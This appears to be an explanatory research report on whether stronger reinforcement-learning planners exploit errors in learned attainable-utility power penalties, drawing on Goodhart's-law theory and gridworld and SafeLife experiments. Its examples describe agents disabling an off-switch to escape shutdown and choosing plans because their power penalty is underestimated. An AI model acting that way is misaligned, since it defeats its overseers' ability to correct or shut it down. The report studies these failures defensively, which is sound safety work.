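# Does a stronger planner exploit errors in learned power estimates more?

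## What is a learned power estimate, and what does it mean to exploit one?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that bring more reward. Designers can subtract a power penalty from the reward to discourage the agent from gaining power, meaning roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They can't measure the agent's power directly, so they have to base the penalty on an estimate learned from data, which is sometimes wrong. An agent that looks for the highest reward after the penalty may therefore choose a plan because the estimate of its power is too low. It is an open question whether this happens more often, or does more damage, as agents become better planners. A stronger planner considers more plans and so comes across more of the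 errors, but a more capable agent may also learn an estimate with fewer errors.

### Why designers penalize power

Designers rarely manage to specify everything they want from an agent. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a robotic assistant in a factory. A mistake in its reward function might send the robot to the wrong place, which the designers can fix afterwards, or make it break expensive equipment, which they can't. The paper treats reward specification as a repeated game in which the designers propose a reward function, the agent optimizes it and the designers correct it. This only works if the agent leaves the designers able to make corrections, so it fails if nobody can switch the agent off.

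*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a state's power as the value the best possible policy could obtain from that state, averaged over many reward functions and excluding the state's own reward. If rewards are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. The paper proves that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which the agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

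The theorems concern optimal policies, which training usually doesn't produce, and some philosophers doubt that they support the conclusions drawn from them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power helps with many goals. But he argues that the catastrophic scenario depends on a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and that neither the theorems nor the leading informal argument establishes it. Money is useful to him too, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it. Even without the catastrophic scenario, preventing broken machinery and agents that avoid being switched off is reason enough to want a power penalty that works.

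### The attainable utility formula

The penalty at the centre of this subject is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which *Conservative Agency* introduced. Attainable utility is the most value an agent could obtain for a given reward function from its present position. The designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions, separate from the task's own, and penalizes each action by how much it changes what the agent could attain for them. In the form given by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, with k auxiliary reward functions, the agent's reward becomes:

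R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/k) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ*(s, a) − Qᵢ*(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action, R(s, a) is the task reward, and ∅ is the no-op, which means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ*(s, a) is the optimal Q-function for the i-th auxiliary reward function. It gives the value the agent would obtain if it took action a now and then pursued that reward function as well as possible. Each absolute difference is how much the action changes attainable utility compared with doing nothing. The sum divided by k is the average change, and the weight λ sets how much that average counts against the task reward. The 2019 version divides the sum by a scaling term instead of by k, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter. The scaling term is typically the total the agent could attain after a no-op.

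The formula uses an absolute value, so it penalizes increases in attainable utility as well as decreases, even though an agent becoming better able to serve its designers may seem harmless. The reason is that an agent can attain nothing once it is shut down. Avoiding an imminent shutdown therefore raises its attainable utility for nearly every reward function, and a penalty on decreases alone would not penalize it. The formula also compares each action with a no-op at that step. A comparison with the starting state would penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. A comparison with a world in which the agent had never acted would give it a reason to undo its own work. For instance, it might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also includes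 an AUP-type penalty, but ranks it strictly above the task instead of trading the two off through a weight.

Outside very small environments, nobody knows Qᵢ*. In practice, the learned power estimate is a learned Q-function, which Turner and colleagues call "a stand-in for the optimal Q-function" in the 2020 paper. They tested in SafeLife, a game with billions of states, and report that auxiliary reward functions built on more dimensions are harder to learn, which presumably makes the Q-function less accurate.

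If every learned Q-value is within δ of the correct one, each absolute difference is off by at most 2δ, because it contains two Q-values. The average is then also off by at most 2δ, and the agent's reward by at most 2λδ. Turner and colleagues use the same step in the 2019 paper to prove that their learned penalty converges. This bound is small only if the error is small for every state and action. An estimator can be accurate on average but badly wrong about a few actions, and a planner that searches for the highest score may well choose one of them.

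The formula also differs from power itself, and better learning does not close that gap. Suppose there is a single auxiliary reward function that gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, and an off-switch that will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Let γ be the discount factor, the number just below 1 that shrinks each later reward. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1−γ), and waiting one step before disabling it is worth γ/(1−γ). The difference is exactly 1, so the penalty for escaping shutdown is 1, even though the Q-values are correct. Comparing disabling the switch with actually being off would give a penalty of 1/(1−γ), or 250 at the paper's default γ of 0.996. *Conservative Agency* proposes using a model of the environment to compare longer stretches of action and inaction.

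### Three plans and one bad estimate

A plan is a sequence of actions, and its penalty is the total over its steps. Its true penalty is the one the formula gives with the correct Q-functions, and its estimated penalty is the one it gives with the learned ones. When the true penalty is the larger of the two, the difference is the underestimate. The proxy score is the task reward minus the estimated penalty, which is all the planner has to go on, and the true score is the task reward minus the true penalty. With the penalty weight set to 1, three invented plans might look like this:

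| Plan | Task reward | True penalty | Estimated penalty | Underestimate | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

A planner that finds only A and B picks A, which has a true score of 4. The estimate for B is also wrong, but not by enough to change the choice. A planner that also finds C picks C, because its proxy score of 7 is well above the others, but its true score is 1. Both planners use the same estimator, and the second does worse because it searches further.

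In this report, exploiting an estimate means choosing a plan because its penalty is underestimated. With the correct penalty, C would have come last. A planner can exploit the estimate just by picking the plan with the highest score, without detecting the error or aiming to take advantage of it.

The example proves only that a wider search can hurt. If we add a plan D with a reward of 10 and a correctly estimated penalty of 2, the widest search picks D, for a true score of 8. Whether wider searches tend to find plans like C or plans like D depends on how common large errors are and how they correlate with reward.

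### Worse in what sense?

From A to C, the underestimate in the chosen plan grows from 0 to 6, the true score drops from 4 to 1, and the agent ends up with much more power if the change measured by the true penalty is a gain. These changes occur together here, but they are separate, and evidence that one occurs is not necessarily evidence that the others do.

Suppose a wider search replaces A with a plan that has a reward of 12, a true penalty of 5 and an estimated penalty of 3. The underestimate grows from 0 to 2 and the change in power from 1 to 5, but the true score rises from 4 to 7. This is an improvement by the designers' own weighting of reward against power, though anyone who wanted a firm limit on the agent's power would consider it worse. Now suppose the search instead finds a plan with a reward of 4.5, a true penalty of 1 and an estimated penalty of 0. Its proxy score is half a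 point higher than A's and its true score is half a point lower, although the change in power is still 1.

The true penalty is also an imperfect measure of power gained. AUP counts losses as well as gains, so an agent is also penalized for destroying its own options. In the gridworlds of *Conservative Agency*, reaching the goal ends the episode and leaves the agent unable to attain anything, so it incurs a large penalty without gaining power. In the off-switch example, by contrast, the agent gains a great deal of power but incurs a penalty of only 1.

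Studies of learned scores differ in which of these they measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, study reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two language model answers a person would prefer. They treat the gap between the proxy score and the true score as the amount of exploitation, which corresponds to the underestimate. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, track the true score instead. As optimization increases, the true score may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They prove that it changes direction at most once for a broad class of selection methods. Neither paper studies power, so both bear on the power penalty by analogy.

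### What makes a planner stronger

A planner can become "more capable" in several ways that can vary separately. It may compare more distinct plans before it chooses, which is its search breadth. It may use a different type of optimizer. For example, one type draws finished candidates and keeps the best, while another trains the policy by gradient steps, which build on each other and can move the policy far from where it began. The planner may also look more steps ahead, which is its planning horizon. A longer horizon gives errors more steps over which to accumulate, but if the penalty also compares longer stretches of action and inaction, it catches delayed effects such as the disabled off-switch. Finally, the agent's estimator may become more accurate, which leaves less error for the planner to exploit through the other improvements.

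An experiment can change some of these while keeping others fixed. In *Conservative Agency*, for example, planners with a perfect model of the environment and a nine-step horizon used auxiliary Q-functions learned by a simpler, model-free agent. This made the planning much better without changing the power estimate.

How much a policy can exploit an estimator's errors also depends a good deal on whether the estimator stays fixed while the policy trains. In the SafeLife experiments, the agent first explores at random for 100,000 steps to collect data for the auxiliary reward function. Turner and colleagues then train the auxiliary Q-network for a million steps and freeze it. The policy trains against the frozen network for 3.9 million steps while the penalty weight rises from 0.001 to 0.1. Any errors in the network when it is frozen remain for the rest of training, so the policy can learn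 to exploit them.

The 2019 gridworld agent, by contrast, updates its auxiliary Q-functions at every step, along with the Q-function that guides its behaviour. Turner and colleagues prove that the learned penalty converges with probability 1 if there are finitely many states and the agent never stops exploring. Errors are therefore temporary in principle, but the agent acts on its estimates long before they converge.

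### Best-of-n, KL divergence and overoptimization

Much of the evidence on optimizing against learned scores comes from language models. Best-of-n, the simplest optimizer, draws n candidates from a policy, computes the proxy score of each and keeps the candidate with the highest score. The method is convenient for experiments because n directly measures search breadth.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point. For an optimized policy π and an initial policy π₀, it is the sum, over all possible outputs x, of π(x) · log(π(x)/π₀(x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and becomes large when π favours outputs that π₀ almost never produced. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues compute it as log n − (n−1)/n. With natural logarithms, that gives about 5.9 for a thousand candidates and 10 for sixty thousand, so the divergence grows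 slowly with the number of candidates. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this expression is an upper bound on the true divergence. For example, if a policy always gives the same answer, choosing among n identical candidates changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different optimizers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n does, both while the true score improves and while it gets worse, and they warn against using it to compare the two methods.

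Overoptimization is optimizing a proxy score past the point where the true score starts to fall. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 test questions. For three language models, the proxy score of the selected answer kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew, while the share of selected answers that were correct peaked and then fell. Overoptimization is narrower than exploitation. If a wider search raises the proxy score by 3 and the true score by 1, the planner may well be exploiting the estimate, but it has not yet overoptimized, and the designers are still better off.

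## Why would a wider search find larger underestimates?

A planner that picks the plan with the highest proxy score will tend to pick one whose penalty is underestimated, even if the estimator is right on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it is the starting point for the argument that power penalties weaken as planners get stronger. How quickly the underestimate grows as the search widens, and whether the designers end up worse off, depend on how the errors are distributed across plans.

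### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero. But an error that raises an option's estimate also makes that option more likely to be chosen, so the chosen option is more likely than the others to have an estimate that is too high. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate.

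*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, when estimates are unbiased, the chosen option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. So its estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's does. Which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the best option's error averages zero, and the chosen option's error must average zero or more. For a power penalty, the estimate is the proxy score. If the agent knows the task reward exactly, any amount by which the proxy score exceeds the true score is an underestimate of the penalty.

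The size of the effect depends on the number of options and how different they are. Suppose all the options are equally good and the errors are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The expected disappointment is then 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Equal options are the worst case, because the errors alone decide which one wins. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With a spacing of one standard deviation the disappointment drops to 0.54, and with two it drops to 0.21. (The original paper had 0.22 and 0.05, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

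Errors that options share do less harm. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high and an overestimated option wins. If the errors always match, the chance is 50% and the average disappointment is zero. A learned Q-function probably makes similar errors on similar plans, so a planner that compares a thousand variants of one plan draws fewer than a thousand independent errors.

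The problem is worse when some plans' scores are estimated less accurately than others. For example, a planner might choose the plan with the highest estimated score from a set of ten. Five have a true score of 10 and an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the other five have a true score of 0 and an error with a standard deviation of 20. All ten estimates are unbiased, but the planner will pick one of the bad plans about four times in five. Learned estimators are prone to this problem because they tend to be least accurate about the plans least like their training data.

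The theorem doesn't imply that adding options increases the disappointment. In the earlier example, adding plan D, whose penalty was estimated correctly, cut the chosen plan's underestimate from 6 to 0. To derive a claim about stronger planners from the optimizer's curse, we need further assumptions about the plans that a wider search adds.

### From decision analysis to capable AI

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. Some AI safety researchers combine it with the optimizer's curse under the name Goodhart's Curse. They claim that an AI optimizing an imperfect measure of what its designers want will, in effect, seek out cases where the measure is too high, and that this gets worse as the AI becomes more powerful. A more powerful AI searches a larger space of plans, so it can find smaller loopholes and exploit them more fully. Better learning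 should remove some of the errors, but not mistakes in how the designers defined the target. Proponents have admitted that they can't state exactly when the argument holds.

Critics of AUP and similar penalties have applied the same reasoning to them. They object that the agent still optimizes just as hard, and that the number it maximizes now includes a second inexact quantity, the estimated penalty. If the designers block one loophole, the search moves on to the nearest plan that the fix doesn't cover. Some of these critics would rather limit how hard the agent optimizes.

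A more favourable view is that AUP measures power well and departs from the intuitive notion only in very odd situations or when something is optimizing against the measure. On this view, the method isn't safe for a superintelligent agent but could still be useful for weaker ones. A planner that maximizes the proxy score is optimizing against the estimate, because every underestimate raises the score. The two sides still disagree about how rare the bad errors are and how strong a planner has to be before it finds them.

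*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates two mathematically different mechanisms that are often conflated in this argument. In "regressional" Goodhart, selecting for a noisy measure also selects for noise. The paper notes that this is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but that the selected cases still do better on the true goal than unselected ones. In "extremal" Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. One of the paper's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can tolerate.

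### Normally distributed errors

In the regressional case, a plan's proxy score is V + e, where V is its true score and e is the error in its penalty, positive for an underestimate and negative for an overestimate. Suppose V and e are independent and normally distributed across plans, with standard deviations s_V and s_e, and e has mean zero. The planner draws n independent plans and picks the one with the highest proxy score.

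The proxy scores are then normally distributed with standard deviation √(s_V² + s_e²). The highest of n lies, on average, m_n of those standard deviations above the mean, where m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. If a plan's proxy score is above average by some amount, the expected share of that amount due to error is s_e²/(s_V² + s_e²), and the rest is a real advantage. Multiplying these together gives:

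expected error of the chosen plan = m_n · s_e² / √(s_V² + s_e²)

expected true score above average = m_n · s_V² / √(s_V² + s_e²)

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the formula for m_n, which is n times the integral of x·Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹·φ(x), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. Here are the results for true scores that vary twice as much as the errors (s_V = 2 and s_e = 1):

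| Plans compared (n) | m_n | Expected error (underestimate) | Expected true score above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.72 | 6.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.17 | 8.70 |

The underestimate grows as the search widens, as the argument predicts, but in this example the true score grows four times as fast. If the errors varied twice as much as the true scores, the last two columns would swap, and the true score would still rise. The designers therefore get a better result from a wider search, even though the proxy score overstates it by more. The agent's power may also grow with the true score.

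The expected underestimate also grows slowly, increasing by a factor of only about 3.2 when the number of plans goes from ten to a million. In *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, Ma and Tian (2025) centre the maximum at √(2 ln n) minus a small correction. For large n, doubling the underestimate therefore requires raising the number of plans to roughly the fourth power. Under this model, even a modest improvement in the estimator, which lowers s_e, could offset a much wider search.

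*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same model but looks only at the options with the highest proxy scores. As the selection gets stricter, the correlation between proxy score and true score within this group falls very slowly towards zero. The proxy score therefore gets worse at ranking these options, but their expected true score still rises. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

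Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that the errors are independent of the true scores. If c is the covariance between the two, the share of a high proxy score that is real becomes (s_V² + c)/(s_V² + s_e² + 2c). They assume that the true scores vary more than the errors, which keeps the share positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. For example, if s_V is 1, s_e is 3 and the correlation is −0.5, the share is −0.5/7, so each extra point of proxy score lowers the true score by about 0.07 points on average. Wider search then makes the outcome steadily worse, even though every distribution is normal. This requires bad plans to have larger underestimates than good ones, which is a real possibility for power penalties.

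### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution than under a normal one, because the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ once x is large. A plan with a proxy score of 10 is then almost certainly a mediocre plan with a huge error, because the chance of a true score above 10 is below 10⁻²³, whereas the chance of an error above 10 is one in a thousand. If the search widens from a thousand plans to a million, the largest error grows from around 10 to around 100, while the highest true score rises only from about 3.2 to 4.9.

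Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the error is independent of the true value, that the error's tail is heavy in a slightly stronger sense than the one above, and that the true value's tail is sufficiently lighter. If we consider only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold and keep raising the threshold, their expected true value returns to the average over all options, which is no better than picking at random. They also prove that when the error is independent but light-tailed, the expected true value rises without limit, as long as the true value has no upper bound.

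El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot how the expected true value changes as selection gets stricter and approaches that limit. When true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the power-law errors are small by comparison, it first rises and then drops sharply back to the average. With exponentially distributed errors, which lie on the border between light and heavy tails, it rises and then levels off. They also derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails. Under this rule, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive even if the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.99, and safely selecting the top 1% takes a correlation of about 0.99995. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an estimator will stay accurate under search.

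Heavy-tailed errors do no harm if the true scores have an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the proxy is then an excellent guide among the highest-scoring options, because an extreme proxy score probably reflects an extremely good option. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies their analysis to general-purpose AI, where the options are trained models instead of plans. It warns that strong optimization will increasingly select the models with the largest discrepancies between proxy and goal.

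Kwa and colleagues tested whether learned scores are heavy-tailed in practice. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two reward models for language models, and used one of the two to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for one model on random tokens. A search for token strings with unusually high scores found only modest ones. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the tests measured scores rather than errors, and sampling reveals little about very rare cases.

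Light tails alone are not enough, however. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error is normally distributed with a large spread for options with a true value between −1 and 1, and zero for all other options. The error averages zero at every true value and has a light tail. But an extreme proxy score almost always comes from the middle group, so the expected true value can't keep rising. They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the better options within the middle group need less error to reach a given score. With either limit, the expected true value stops rising. They suspect that this kind of dependence between error and true value explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall when optimizing against reward models that, on their evidence, are probably light-tailed.

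### Rare blind spots

Under the extremal mechanism, the estimator may instead be accurate for nearly all plans and badly wrong about a few. Suppose it is badly wrong about a share p of all plans. A search of n independent plans will include at least one of these with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, this is 0.1% for a thousand plans, about 10% for a hundred thousand, 63% for a million and nearly 100% for ten million. The chance is negligible until n approaches 1/p, then rises to near certainty within a couple of orders of magnitude.

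A rare blind spot would be much harder to notice in testing than normally distributed errors. With normal errors, the gap between proxy and true score widens gradually as the search widens, so designers could measure it for weak planners and extrapolate. If a blind spot affects one plan in a million, a hundred test runs of a planner that compares a thousand plans would have less than a 10% chance of finding it. A planner that compares a million plans would encounter it in most of its decisions.

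A planner exploits a blind spot only if a plan in it outscores every ordinary plan the search has found, and the best ordinary score rises as the search widens. Among a million ordinary plans with normally distributed scores, the best is expected to be 4.86 standard deviations above average. An otherwise average plan in a blind spot needs an underestimate larger than that to win. A small underestimate may therefore never change which plan is chosen, even in a very wide search.

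Narrow planners aren't safe either if people use them often enough. A planner that compares a thousand plans per decision will have compared a million after a thousand decisions, so it has the same 63% chance of having encountered a blind spot. But only about one in a thousand of its decisions will involve one. That rate might be tolerable if each mistake is recoverable, but it might not be if a single mistake lets the agent avoid being switched off.

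The formula assumes that plans are drawn independently, but real planners don't search that way. If blind-spot plans are clustered together, a planner that starts far from them might not reach them even after comparing many plans. But a planner that improves its best plan step by step could reach a blind spot much faster than random sampling would. AUP may have had blind spots when Turner and colleagues applied it to SafeLife, because the data for the auxiliary reward function came from random exploration. An agent acting at random would presumably seldom carry out a long, coordinated plan to gain power, so the estimator may have had little data about such plans.

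### A theorem about fully informed agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closest to proving that greater capability leads to more loophole-finding. It compares a very capable agent, which knows its environment and picks the policy that maximizes a fixed proxy reward, with an uninformed policy, such as a neural network with random weights. A robot running the random network will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot maximizing a randomly chosen reward function might rearrange the world in ways nobody wants.

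Under their first theorem, the proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designers' true reward function for the capable agent to reach a given safety threshold. p is an upper limit on the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coin flips, one with a probability of heads equal to the safety threshold and the other with a probability of heads equal to the value of optimizing an unrelated reward function, counting negative rewards as zero. For example, with invented values of 0.5 for the threshold, 0.01 for the value of optimizing the unrelated reward function and one in a million for p, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits.

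A second theorem covers agents that must stay close to the best uninformed policies. However few bits the designers can supply, some proxy and strength of constraint let the agent do better than an uninformed policy. The theorem assumes only that policies which look equally good in advance sometimes turn out differently. Together, the two theorems support the idea that a flawed objective can be useful to a constrained optimizer but disastrous for an unconstrained one.

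These theorems don't settle the question for learned power penalties, though. They describe two extremes and don't show how quickly an agent in between finds more loopholes as it improves. The first theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of a similar one. Learned estimators are useful largely because similar situations tend to have similar values, so this assumption rules out most of what learning could contribute. The proxy is also fixed before the agent learns about its environment, which excludes estimators that improve along with the agent. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective during use as a possible remedy.

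### What is different about penalties

In the simplest models above, any plan can have any error, but AUP limits how much a plan's penalty can be underestimated. The penalty is an average of absolute values, so its estimate can't go below zero, however wrong the learned Q-functions are, and the underestimate can't exceed the true penalty. In the earlier example, plan A has a true penalty of 1 and could gain at most one point from a bad estimate, while plan C could gain up to eight. Only plans that greatly change the agent's attainable utility can have very large underestimates, and these include the plans that gain the most power.

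The cap offers some protection because a plan's proxy score can never exceed its task reward. An agent that finds a complete blind spot therefore behaves as though it had no penalty, and it has no incentive to gain power beyond what helps with the task. Doing nothing also has an estimated penalty of zero at every step, because the formula then compares the no-op with itself. A plan that gains power must therefore earn more task reward than doing nothing in order to score higher.

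But the cap also makes it unlikely that errors are independent of true scores, and the reassuring result in the normal case depended on that independence. Other things being equal, a plan with a large true penalty has a low true score and more room for an underestimate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in an extreme form of this pattern, the expected true value can fall without limit as selection gets stricter. In their construction, the errors average zero and have the same variance for every option, but the tail is thicker for worse options. AUP's errors can't follow that construction exactly, since its penalties are bounded when the auxiliary rewards are, but the tendency may be similar.

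A wider search can make outcomes worse even without a heavy tail or a rare blind spot, if the estimator is consistently too low for tempting plans. Suppose each unit of true penalty comes with 0.8 units of task reward, because power helps with the task, and the estimated penalty is always half the true one. Each additional unit of true penalty then lowers the true score by 0.2 but raises the proxy score by 0.3. The agent will therefore choose the plan that gains the most power among those it has found, and the outcome gets worse whenever a wider search finds a plan that gains more. With an accurate estimator, the agent would choose the plan that gains the least power.

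Even unbiased noise in the Q-values favours powerful actions, because it narrows the gap between their penalties and those of harmless actions. If an action makes no difference to attainable utility, its penalty should be zero, but the formula takes the absolute value of the estimated difference, so an error in either direction produces a positive penalty. For a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, that penalty averages about 0.8s. For an action whose true difference is 2s, the same noise raises the average penalty by less than 0.02s.

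Using several auxiliary reward functions can help, because the penalty averages over them. If there are ten and the estimator is wrong about only one, the plan avoids at most that function's term, which has a weight of one tenth. The benefit is much smaller if all ten learned Q-functions make the same error, which could happen if they learn from the same data.

The cap on underestimates also rises as the agent gets stronger. In a small gridworld, or for a planner that looks only a few steps ahead, there may be no plan with a large true penalty, and so no large underestimate to find. A more capable planner can find ways of gaining power that a weaker one would miss, and their larger true penalties leave room for larger underestimates. Attainable utility can reach 250, as in the off-switch example, so the penalty for a single action could be underestimated by nearly that much before weighting.

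## What have experiments with power penalties shown?

In experiments, agents trained with AUP usually cause fewer side effects than agents trained without it, even when the penalty comes from a learned Q-function. This held in small gridworlds and in SafeLife, a much larger game. But these results are weak evidence about whether a stronger planner would get around the penalty. The researchers didn't systematically vary the planner's strength while keeping the estimate fixed, and they measured side effects, such as damaged objects, instead of power.

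### Five small gridworlds

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested AUP in five gridworlds. Each gridworld has a few dozen states and a possible side effect that the reward function ignores. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and it earns a reward of 1 for completing a task. The penalty uses 30 random auxiliary reward functions, which give every state a value between 0 and 1 and contain no information about which side effects matter.

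The main AUP agent learned its auxiliary Q-functions by tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for each pair of state and action and updates it with experience. It trained for 6,000 episodes, exploring randomly at a high rate for the first 4,000 and at a low rate after that. This agent is "model-free", meaning it has no model of the environment to plan with. The nine-step planner mentioned earlier used the auxiliary Q-values this agent had learned. The level names below come from an early version of the paper.

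| Level | Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Model-free AUP | AUP planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Dog | Bumping into a pacing dog | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Survival | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Conveyor | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Passes | Passes | Passes |
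| Sushi | Stopping a person from eating a dish of sushi | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The paper's ablation study also tested the alternative penalty designs discussed earlier. The planner that penalized only decreases failed Survival, the one that compared against the starting state failed both Survival and Sushi, and the one that compared against a world where the agent never acted failed Conveyor. All these planners used the same learned Q-values, so the failures came from the penalty design, not from errors in the estimate. The model-free agent would have failed Survival even with exact Q-values, because of its one-step comparison.

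This study comes closest to testing a weaker and a stronger planner against the same estimate when it compares the model-free agent with the AUP planner. The AUP planner did better in Survival and equally well in the other four levels, so there is no sign that it exploited errors in the estimate. However, its penalty also differed because it compared outcomes up to nine steps ahead, and this difference is why it did better in Survival.

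The environment was also so small that the planner had very little to exploit. Taking one of five actions at each of nine steps gives about two million possible sequences, but they all lead to the same few dozen states. The learner probably visited most of those states many times in 6,000 episodes, so errors that only a wide search would find are unlikely.

When Turner and colleagues varied the discount factor, the model-free agent did best at about 0.996 and got worse as the factor approached 1. They attribute the decline to the Q-values needing more experience to learn. This is consistent with less accurate estimates making the penalty less effective, but changing the discount factor also changes the penalty and how heavily the agent weights later rewards.

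### The Sushi anomaly

In an early version of the gridworld experiments, the model-free agent sometimes interfered with the sushi when the impact budget N, which sets how lenient the penalty is, was 90. This was odd because AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Doing nothing lets the person eat the sushi, so the agent shouldn't have gained anything by interfering.

Turner suspected that the cause was online learning, in which the agent acts on Q-values while it is still learning them. A planner with the same budget and the same learned auxiliary Q-values consistently behaved well. He later confirmed this explanation and updated the paper.

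Only the weaker agent misbehaved, although the stronger planner should have been more likely to find any large, exploitable error in the auxiliary Q-values. An agent can evidently cause side effects under a learned penalty because it optimizes badly, and in such cases a more capable agent would do better. But this result comes from one setting in one tiny level, so we can infer little from it about planners that search much larger spaces.

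### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced SafeLife in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) to test whether reinforcement learning agents avoid side effects. The game builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells. It should leave the existing green patterns alone, but its reward doesn't depend on them. Avoiding damage is hard because the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

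SafeLife has too many states for an agent to learn Q-values for a reward function that assigns a random number to each one. In their 2020 experiments, Turner and colleagues instead trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, on observations from random exploration. The autoencoder reduced each observation to a single number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. They trained a Q-network on this reward and froze the network before training the policy.

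The comparison agent used the same training algorithm but no penalty. The side effect score measures how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from the one that would have existed if the agent had done nothing.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells (easy version) | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
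| Create grey cells, with more green cells to avoid | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Side effects stayed below the unpenalized agent's level on all four tasks. They should have returned to that level if the policy had learned to exploit the frozen network's errors and evade the penalty completely, so this is reasonable evidence that a learned penalty can remain effective under a moderate amount of optimization.

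It is harder to tell whether the policy exploited the network to a lesser degree, because nobody can compute the exact Q-function for SafeLife and so nobody knows the true penalty of the policy's behaviour. The remaining side effects could come from underestimates, from a penalty weight that was too low, or from damage that made little difference to this auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on the first task, where AUP achieved its largest reduction, so poor tuning may explain some of the weaker results. The penalty weight also rose a hundredfold during training, which would have made even a clear trend in side effects difficult to interpret, since a heavier penalty could hide growing exploitation.

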